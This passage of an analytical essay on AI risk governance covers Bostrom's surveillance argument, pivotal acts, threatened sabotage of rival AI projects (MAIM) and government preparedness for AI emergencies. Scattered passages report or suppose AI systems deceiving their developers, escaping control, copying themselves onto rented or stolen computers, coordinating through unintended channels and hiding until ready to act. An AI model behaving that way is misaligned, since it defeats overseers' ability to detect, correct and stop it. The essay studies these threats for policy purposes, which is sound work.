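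Bostrom also warns that only hours or days might separate a dangerous discovery from the first attack, so the means of stopping it would have to exist beforehand. That makes his case closer than Yudkowsky's to Massumi's idea of pre-emption. Yudkowsky fears a particular technology, whereas Bostrom's surveillance system would watch everyone for a danger that nobody has yet named. A good defence can close a single vulnerability, but no finding could show that the urn holds no black ball, so the general reason for the system would never expire.

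### Whether Bostrom recommends surveillance

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) presents Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of an "uncritical embrace of security logics" among scholars of existential risk. It makes three main objections. First, talk of protecting "humanity" hides the question of who decides what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry expect that to be a global security elite. Second, such talk treats risks as threats. A threat, such as an army at the border, leads fairly directly to harm, whereas a risk is only a condition that makes harm possible. Such conditions are everywhere, so a government that treats them as threats can justify emergency measures almost anywhere. Third, the idea of security developed alongside the nation state, and applying it to the whole planet may bring in a world state without anyone having argued for one.

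Cremer and Kemp note that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and that it became part of the basis for a lasting system of surveillance. They also quote an earlier paper in which Bostrom wrote that a decision to develop a technology capable of causing extinction "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", which could justify a pre-emptive strike. MIRI's draft treaty applies similar reasoning to an unauthorised training run.

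Bostrom's text is more careful than these criticisms suggest. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, as The Next Web (2019) pointed out, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for surveillance and global governance. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

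His description pushes the reader towards universal surveillance, though he does not simply recommend it. He argues that the hypothesis is a reason to favour these powers, and he acknowledges saying almost nothing about their possible drawbacks. He also suggests that a well-meant surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, which is a reason to start early.

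The criticism is also limited, because it does not show that the urn has no black ball. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery and some glass, most people would want the police to find the bomb-makers, even though it would still matter who spoke for humanity.

### Using the feared technology

The answers to the four questions are mixed for a pivotal act. People have named the threat, and the act would come before anyone had built a catastrophic AI, which both suggest precaution. But unlike a moratorium, which can succeed without creating anything, a pivotal act would require the people carrying it out to build the kind of technology they fear and then transform the world with it. A pivotal act should be classified by its mode of action, as geoengineering was in Anderson's example, and is therefore pre-emption.

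An AI that burns chips differs from treaty inspectors in what happens if it fails, even if both are only tools for imposing a halt from outside. A superintelligence that fails could itself cause the catastrophe, rather than just leaving the original danger in place as failed inspections would.

Cremer and Kemp discuss geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. An AI that held back every other AI project might create a similar problem. If it broke down after twenty years, other groups could resume with twenty years' more knowledge, and the world might have made no other preparations.

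The fourth question, what finding would end the measure, has to be answered before an act like this, because nobody could undo it. A laboratory could say what would make it cancel the act, such as an enforceable treaty or signs that its own AI was deceptive. But outsiders can't check those conditions if nobody will describe the act.

The plan requires secrecy because competitors who knew the date could hide their chips or strike first. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The laboratory would also have to act quickly, before others caught up. Secrecy and speed both leave less time for anyone to find a mistake.

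The plan also gives enormous power to whoever decides that the moment has come, and the danger of a wrong decision grows with the number of people who could make it. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that n laboratories could each carry out a pivotal act, and that each has an independent chance p of wrongly concluding that it must. Then

chance that at least one acts wrongly = 1 − (1 − p)^n

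If five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With ten laboratories it is about 65 percent. Consulting the other laboratories first would reduce the danger, but secrecy prevents that.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain to be worse. Suppose an act has a 40 percent chance of causing human extinction and otherwise removes the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is 95 percent likely without the act would expect it to cut the risk by more than half, while someone who puts that figure at 5 percent would expect it to make extinction eight times as likely. Under a unilateral plan, the more worried person can act without the other's agreement.

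### How far the comparison with Iraq holds

The case for a pivotal act resembles the case for invading Iraq. In both, proponents argue that waiting for clear proof means waiting too long, and one party claims the right to act for everyone. Both kinds of action can also make the danger worse. A laboratory that prepares to disable its rivals, for example, gives them a reason to work faster.

But Yudkowsky argues mainly that well-meaning engineers would cause a catastrophe by accident, so he doesn't need to show that anyone is hostile. His argument depends on claims about technology and institutions that people can investigate, whereas the double conditional relied on what Saddam Hussein would have done with weapons he lacked.

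| Premise | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| One misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone | Ordinary defences and other AIs keep containing hostile AIs as they become more capable |
| Many groups will soon be able to build one | Progress in training methods slows, or controls on chips work |
| Persuasion and law will not stop them all | The main AI powers sign a treaty and inspectors can enforce it |
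| The first builder can trust its own AI | AIs that seemed safe turn out to deceive their developers |

None of this evidence would be conclusive, particularly about AIs far stronger than any that exist, but it could still change a reasonable person's mind. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived people more than its predecessor, already counts against the last premise, because a developer should not rely on a model to disarm the world if it cannot trust one enough to sell it.

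After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators could search the country and report that the weapons were not there. If an AI had destroyed the world's chips, investigators could read the records of the projects it stopped, but they could never find out whether those projects would have ended safely. The laboratory could therefore always claim that its rivals would have destroyed the world.

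## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

A pivotal act would let one laboratory with a powerful enough AI shut down all the others. A foreign government that saw this coming would have a strong motive to shut down the laboratory first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that governments would do so, and that knowing this could deter any of them from trying to build a superintelligence alone. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Schmidt had previously run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

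### The proposal

The argument for threatening sabotage is that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might dominate all the others, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before its builders could finish. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek a monopoly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by Hendrycks and Schmidt, adds that the United States should state the threat openly, since rivals have to know about it.

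The responses escalate from covert interference in a project to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down.

These threats work only while each side can still damage the other's projects. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and that most laboratories have lax security. They want governments to avoid protecting projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. The original proposal also favoured building data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would not kill civilians. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could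 block the other's missiles might be tempted to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. It seems to be both a forecast that governments will be willing and able to sabotage dangerous projects and a recommendation that they remain so.

### The nuclear parallel

MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear retaliation comes only after an attack, and never happens if no one attacks, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival had harmed anyone. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to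 disarm the other by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They call MAIM "AI preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think this comparison answers some of the objections. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and clear attribution, among other things. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government whoever the saboteur is.

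The reply works for a single attack that wrecks a project, but not for the lower steps of the ladder. Those steps are warnings, and a government can't heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it or why.

### Four conditions for stable deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Most concern drawing a clear line, detecting when someone crosses it, and making a threat that the other side believes and fears. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND adds reassurance as a condition, which gives a government something to gain by holding back.

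| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | The launch of a missile | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive gradually |
| Detection | Radar and satellites | Spies, and inferences from chips and buildings |
| A credible and limited response | Credible, but hardly limited | Mild sabotage may only delay a project, and severe sabotage may start a war |
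| A reward for restraint | Each side survives | Uncertain, unless the rival also holds back |

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, suggests a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. MIRI objects that a country could approach this in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. It would also be hard to tell when a country had crossed the line. METR's researchers disagreed over whether Anthropic had doubled the pace of AI progress even though they had the company's confidential figures, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information.

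Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold also expects many laboratories at many sites to work on superintelligence, which would strain any spy agency's resources. Wildeford and Delaney think developers could learn to spread training across scattered or underground data centres, which would make a project harder to attack as well as to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* would rely partly on AI-assisted inspection once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet.

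Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

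The comparison only partly helps them. A government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing so, even if it doesn't know what the response will be. But a company training a better programming assistant may not know beforehand how much AI research the assistant will be able to do.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Suppose that winning the race is worth W to a government, that sabotage succeeds with probability q, and that successful sabotage also does damage D beyond ending the project. If S is what the government gains by holding back, it has reason to do so only when

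S > (1 − q) × W − q × D

Suppose W, the value of racing without being sabotaged, is 100. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten but does no further damage, racing is still worth 10 on average, so a government that gains nothing from restraint will race. This is close to an objection by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a government may as well carry on because sabotage would take no more from it than stopping would, namely its AI programme. If successful sabotage also does 20 units of further damage, racing is worth −8 and the threat works. But if sabotage succeeds only half the time, the same damage leaves racing worth 40. To deter the government at those odds, the saboteur would have to raise the further damage above 100, or keep it at 20 and make restraint worth more than 40.

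MIRI doubts that sabotage would be reliable, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a model. Its essay describes exercises in which people played out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept going, at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but they suggest that sabotage might become a routine nuisance.

More damaging threats deter better but are harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was not worth the risk. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on relatively cheap and quiet methods. *Against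 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to these methods, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival ignores it. Threats against the riskiest methods might push developers towards safer ones, and a government that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. They add that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. That is a reasonable defence, since governments may well consider sabotage even without a doctrine. But a doctrine that encourages them to prepare for sabotage could also make it more likely.

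### From a threat to an attack

Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is quickly pulling ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. An example with invented numbers illustrates how such a mistake could lead to an attack.

Suppose Washington starts with a 5 percent estimate that China is secretly bidding for dominance. It thinks large chip purchases are 80 percent likely if China is doing this and 20 percent likely if not, so seeing them raises its estimate to 17 percent. The United States would lose 100 units if China dominated it. Disabling the Chinese project would certainly work, but would bring a loss of 25 units, including the likely retaliation. An attack is therefore worthwhile only if Washington's estimate is above 25 percent. At 17 percent, Washington relies on its threat of sabotage instead.

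Washington also steps up its spying. China notices, fears sabotage and starts moving its data centres underground. A country seeking dominance would do this with 90 percent probability, but one that was only frightened might do it with 60 percent probability. Washington's estimate that China is seeking dominance therefore rises to 24 percent, still slightly too low for it to act.

Then an adviser points out that China must be making the same calculations about American projects. She estimates a 10 percent chance that China will strike first and puts the loss to the United States at 40. Waiting now carries an extra expected loss of 4, so the threshold for attacking falls to 21 percent, and the United States attacks.

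| What Washington knows or fears | Estimated chance of a Chinese bid | Attack worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5% | 25% |
| Large chip purchases | 17% | 25% |
| Data centres moving underground | 24% | 25% |
| The same, and China may strike first | 24% | 21% |

Nobody in this scenario wants a war, and Washington estimates only a 24 percent chance that China's project is a bid for dominance. Part of the evidence against China is its reaction to American spying. The scenario ends in what Arnold calls a "preemptive spiral", in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

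The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a very advanced AI could not make a country highly confident of destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the opponent could use decoys, submarines and other ways of delivering a bomb. If he is right, China's lead would be harmful but bearable. If the harm were 50 units instead of 100, the threshold in the last row would be 42 percent and Washington would wait. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false fear of domination could have the same effect as a well-founded one.

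Fear of coming second could also lead a government to rush its own project instead of attacking its rival's. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a government might launch an unfinished and unsafe AI to keep the other side from launching first.

### Deterrence, pre-emption and the four questions

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is deterrence, which Anderson names as a separate logic but does not analyse. The threat succeeds if nobody has to carry it out. Carrying it out would be pre-emption, or what strategists would mostly call a preventive attack. The attacker would have to infer the danger, because nobody would have built a superintelligence yet.

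The mode of action is harder to classify, because sabotage halts a project from outside, as a moratorium does, but MAIM also relies on provoking a response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival refuses to negotiate and protects its projects despite earlier escalation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. An early attack therefore helps produce the evidence for a later one. This closely resembles Massumi's idea of provoking a threat into taking a definite form. The scenario shows that a frightened but innocent country could supply the same confirmation.

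Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to a form of deterrence whose stability is easier to verify. By then, inspections could supplement espionage and sabotage. The threat could therefore be replaced, but an attack, like a pivotal act, could not be undone, whatever was learned later.

While the threat lasts, it justifies more spying and more offensive capability, because a government has to know what its rivals are building and be able to carry out its threat. MAIM needs openness, but it also gives each government strong reasons to hide its progress. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to seem further behind than it was. He adds that a spy sent to monitor a laboratory can also steal its methods, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out even if it has nothing to hide.

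### Inspection and resilience

An agreement would seek the same restraint through evidence that both sides can inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence is the realistic way to reach one, since governments won't accept inspectors without a strong reason. MIRI calls this circular because a government needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, but under MAIM it uses the threat to gain that access. MIRI does not object to threats as such, and its own draft treaty allows attacks as a last resort. It would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

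Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This would help less with MAIM's main concern, an intelligence recursion, because one could begin in a commercial laboratory.

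Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would combine inspection with a form of agreed sabotage. Under the plan in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would verify each other's projects, and each might hold an off-switch for any computing capacity the other added after the deal. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. Destroying the hardware would be less likely to start a war because both sides would have agreed to this in advance.

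Others think any such deal would favour China. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argued in July 2026 that China is behind in important areas and gains if everyone else slows down. It also considers AI too general a technology to monitor with the methods arms inspectors use to count weapons.

Researchers at RAND spent much of 2026 developing an alternative that depends less on rivals' agreement. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own and prepares its society for AI-enabled attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient without trying to slow progress. Much of this is preparedness in Anderson's terms.

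Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat, and he admits that a sharp threshold could change this. His plan also conflicts with MAIM in practice, because a country that followed it would disperse and fortify its data centres, and a rival that believed in MAIM could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Treating AI as a security threat

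Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. A politician or official presents something as a threat to survival, and an audience that accepts this will tolerate measures it would normally reject. The term does not imply that the threat is false.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguish threat language from risk language. Threat language names an adversary and can justify secrecy and exceptional measures, while risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports safety margins and regulation. In their coding, "regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary"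 18 times.

They conclude that governments should manage AI's dangers as risks, through ordinary policy, because this makes lasting cooperation easier. The word counts can't prove that, since they measure how people talk, not how well their policies work. But the distinction between risks and threats to survival fits MAIM, which treats a rival's research project as a threat to national survival and uses that to justify attacking a country that has not attacked anyone.

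American policy moved further towards treating AI as a security matter in 2026. *Locked Down*, an essay Leicht wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, describes how the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for a time. A new executive order gave the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, the job of defining which models are a national security matter. Leicht considers this trend inevitable because the dangers are real and no government will ignore them, but he fears it will concentrate power in the intelligence agencies.

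His remedy is to spread that power among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. After the break-in, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of finding out what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If an intelligence agency had investigated instead, the findings would probably have been secret, and a foreign government worried about the same model would have had to rely on its spies to learn them.

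## Government plans for an AI emergency

Pauses, caps, company safeguards, pivotal acts and threats of sabotage are all meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Governments have also begun to plan how they would respond if one happened anyway. Anderson calls this preparedness, and two older cases show how it works.

### Dark Winter and the Civil Contingencies Act

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve former senior American officials played members of the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter. In the scenario, someone had released smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. The players had to make decisions as the disease spread, and five journalists from CBS, the BBC and other organisations took part in a mock press conference.

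Drawing on research by Andrew Lakoff, Anderson describes how the exercise participants' surprise and horror at the country's lack of preparation later became testimony in Senate and House hearings. That testimony created a sense of urgency about bioterrorism and strengthened the case for spending more on defences.

An exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may close an airport, or that the country has too little vaccine, but it can't show that an attack is likely or how fast the disease would spread, because the organisers decide these things beforehand. Dark Winter's designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, a number some epidemiologists thought too high. It is also hard to know how much of the later spending resulted from Dark Winter, because the anthrax letters followed within months.

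Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 followed the millennium bug, a fuel crisis and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. It defines an emergency largely by its consequences, such as serious damage to human welfare, so local authorities and emergency services have the same duties to plan whether a flood or an epidemic causes the damage. Ministers can also make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days unless renewed.

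Dark Winter rehearsed one disaster in detail, while the Act built a capacity to respond to many. A detailed plan may be for the wrong disaster, and a general one may lack something a particular disaster requires, such as a vaccine.

### From one scenario to many

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to apply this kind of planning to AI in the United States. It examined three scenarios: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, an AI speeds up a company's research tenfold, and some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. The study recommended regular drills, a federal response unit and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise such an emergency.

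It also recommended placing inspectors inside AI companies and protecting models from theft, which are ways to prevent an emergency. Many writers on AI use "preparedness" broadly enough to include prevention, as OpenAI does in the name of its Preparedness Framework. In Anderson's narrower sense, preparedness covers only measures for responding to an emergency and recovering from it.

The first federal exercise on an AI incident took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts from governments and companies. The organisers did not disclose what incident they simulated.

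Exercises have since become common. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day of scenarios, which CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes. The closest successor to Dark Winter is a set of ten American exercises in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported on them in April, after 119 officials and specialists had taken part.

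In July, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) described three more table-top exercises, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. American lawmakers took part in their own exercise that month, responding to simulated AI-enabled attacks on the country's infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

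These exercises share Dark Winter's limitation. A minister who spends a day handling an imaginary AI pandemic may come away convinced that one is coming, though the exercise provided no evidence of that. Tests of real AI systems can supply some of the missing evidence. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that four major chatbots had generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, drew lessons from this for training fire and ambulance crews. The finding shows that the chatbots will produce such plans, but not that the plans would work.

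### Predict, then act

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) argues that governments plan for emergencies in the wrong order. Officials first predict which threats are most likely and most harmful, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The response to COVID-19 suffered because the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

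The method is even less suited to AI, because experts disagree widely about when dangerous systems will arrive. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

The likelihood limit can exclude events with a large expected harm. Suppose an event that would kill everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be 690 lives a year, more than 40 percent of the number who die on Britain's roads. The assessment would leave out an event that was equally deadly but slightly less likely.

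For AI, the two-year horizon is probably the more serious problem. Some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above the likelihood limit, so officials who accepted those forecasts could include the risks. But officials who expected a danger in 2030 would have to wait until 2028 to include it, which might leave too little time to pass laws or train people. The UK government assigns a lead department to every risk in the assessment, so an omitted risk may have no department in charge of it.

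### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government would need to be able to do. For example, suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government doesn't need to estimate how likely this is before asking who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down.

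Their method has three steps.

1. Planners collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, so that the scenarios don't all resemble the one that worries officials most.
2. They rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.
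3. They choose which capabilities to build according to a stated rule. One government might favour whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, while another might insure only against the worst.

The full version has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 combinations for experts to assess. The pilot covered only 13 capabilities, and one or two of the researchers rated each capability themselves.

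They judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Loss of control was the most demanding class of threat, and in some of its scenarios 12 of the 13 were indispensable. Existing institutions could handle more of the response to biological and cyber threats.

Getting institutions to act together, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while restricting the use of the dangerous model came first with 32 percent. Coordination is therefore useful in almost every scenario, but it rarely ends a crisis without some means of stopping the AI.

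The pilot is too small to establish a ranking, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The method also still relies partly on prediction. Counting every scenario equally treats them all as equally important, and when several scenarios fitted the same description, the team chose the most severe. A government that bought capabilities on this basis might spend too much on rare disasters. The method's main advantage is that anyone can see which scenarios were included and challenge the selection.

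Its easiest recommendation to carry out is to decide in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis. This does not depend on the ranking, and it makes sense even if AI never causes a large emergency, because it requires little more than negotiation between departments.

### Plans that governments have adopted

China was early to put AI into a national emergency plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) describes the provisions. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines set out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity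 and four phases of response: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues want China to go further by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safeguards. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, which interest them more than fire escapes. In Anderson's terms, such codes are precaution or prevention rather than preparedness, which is where fire escapes belong, so most of the paper's recommendations are not preparedness, despite its title. Its suggestions for the last two phases include suspending access to a dangerous model, investigating failures without blaming individuals, and rehearsing past incidents.

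The United States has a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016. A December 2024 draft update grades incidents from white, for an insignificant event, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives, as Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The plan would be useful if AI agents attacked the power grid. It would be less useful against a pathogen designed with AI's help, and it doesn't settle what to do about the AI itself.

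Britain has moved fastest since the incidents of summer 2026. The ministerial statement *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), made on 7 September, committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In one of the incidents it described, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended. Another occurred at the government's own AI Security Institute, which stopped the relevant work and investigated.

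Narayan said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but that the organisations affected had all met the security standards in their own countries. Having recognised standards clearly did not guarantee that people followed good practice, or that the standards required enough of it, which is a strong argument for having some capacity to respond.

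Five weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to such incidents, which could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers would also consider how organisations should report near misses. As of October, Britain had funding and a programme of work, but no published plan for who would do what in an AI emergency.

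### When a company's safeguards fail

Governments would depend heavily on AI companies in an emergency, because the companies run the models and could usually spot a problem first. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that company policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how the company would coordinate with others after one.

Even a very good safeguard eventually fails if people rely on it often enough. If it works 99 percent of the time and faces 100 independent serious tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Some failures also don't fit the categories in company policies. For example, an AI might copy itself outside the company but be unable to improve itself, and it would be unclear whether this was a contained security breach or the start of something worse.

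Mengesha argues that companies neglect preparation because each has a reason to leave it to others. A company that keeps staff and equipment on standby bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits from a faster response. Vague plans also leave managers free to decide later. Other fields have dealt with similar problems by setting duties in advance. For instance, the International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

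The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, an AI company might expect its cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, while the provider plans to wait for a court order.

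Companies with better plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised. However, a company can write an excellent plan without being able to carry it out. Unannounced drills would test that ability better than reviewing documents, though they would cost more.

Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, and argues only that response has received too little attention. Most published company policies lack arrangements for response, which supports this argument.

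### The four questions

Preparedness measures build a capacity to respond and repair, and they work by limiting the damage. Governments build this capacity before an emergency and use it afterwards. They can do so without defining the threat very precisely, because the same people, powers and supplies may help in several kinds of emergency.

Governments need to be prepared for AI emergencies whatever research finds, just as they need fire brigades. AI incidents seem likely to keep happening, though mostly small ones, so a modest permanent capacity to respond is easy to defend. Emergency powers need more care, because officials could do real harm by misusing a power to cut off computing or search a company's systems. The 30-day limit on emergency regulations in the Civil Contingencies Act is a good model for such powers.

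Preparations can also become outdated. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a fixed set of fifteen scenarios from the mid-2000s, twelve of them about terrorism, continued to shape American planning long after the threats had changed. Governments should therefore decide in advance when they will review an AI plan, even if they never expect to abandon it.

Planners assume that the event will happen, so preparedness alone gives them no reason to slow AI down. It tends instead to justify permanent emergency staff, spending on resilience and continued development. Narayan's statement openly links preparedness with continued development. In it, Narayan promises that as Britain invests in using more powerful AI, it will invest "in parallel" in understanding and controlling the technology and recovering from failures.

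### No aftermath

Preparedness measures such as rest centres, spare communications and recovery plans help the survivors of a disaster, so they are useless if nobody survives. Anyone who expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky does, will think that spending on the aftermath takes money away from prevention.

This is correct about the final stage of such a catastrophe, but it leaves out everything less severe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The incidents of 2026 were partial, and people stopped them. Most AI emergencies would probably leave nearly everyone alive and in need of electricity, hospitals and government.

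A quick response might also stop a small emergency from becoming a large one. Suppose that ten copies of an AI are running on stolen computers, that their number doubles every d days, and that responders can shut down no more than 10,000 copies. After t days there are

10 × 2^(t/d) copies

Without preparation, a government takes two weeks to act instead of three days, because its agencies first have to agree on who is in charge.

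| The number of copies doubles every | Copies after 3 days | Copies after 14 days | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 13 | 40 | Either government |
| Day | 80 | About 164,000 | Only the prepared one |
| Six hours | About 41,000 | As many as the available computers can run | Neither |

The figures are invented, but they show that preparation matters most for emergencies that unfold at moderate speed. It makes no difference in a slow emergency, and a very fast one is over before anyone can respond. An AI that hid until it was ready to act would count as a fast emergency, however slowly it had spread, because responders can't begin until someone notices it.

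The objection therefore shows that preparedness is not enough on its own, but it doesn't justify doing without it. How much weight the objection deserves depends on whether dangerous AIs would give any warning. Amodei and Häggström disagree over whether to slow down or stop because they disagree about that same question.

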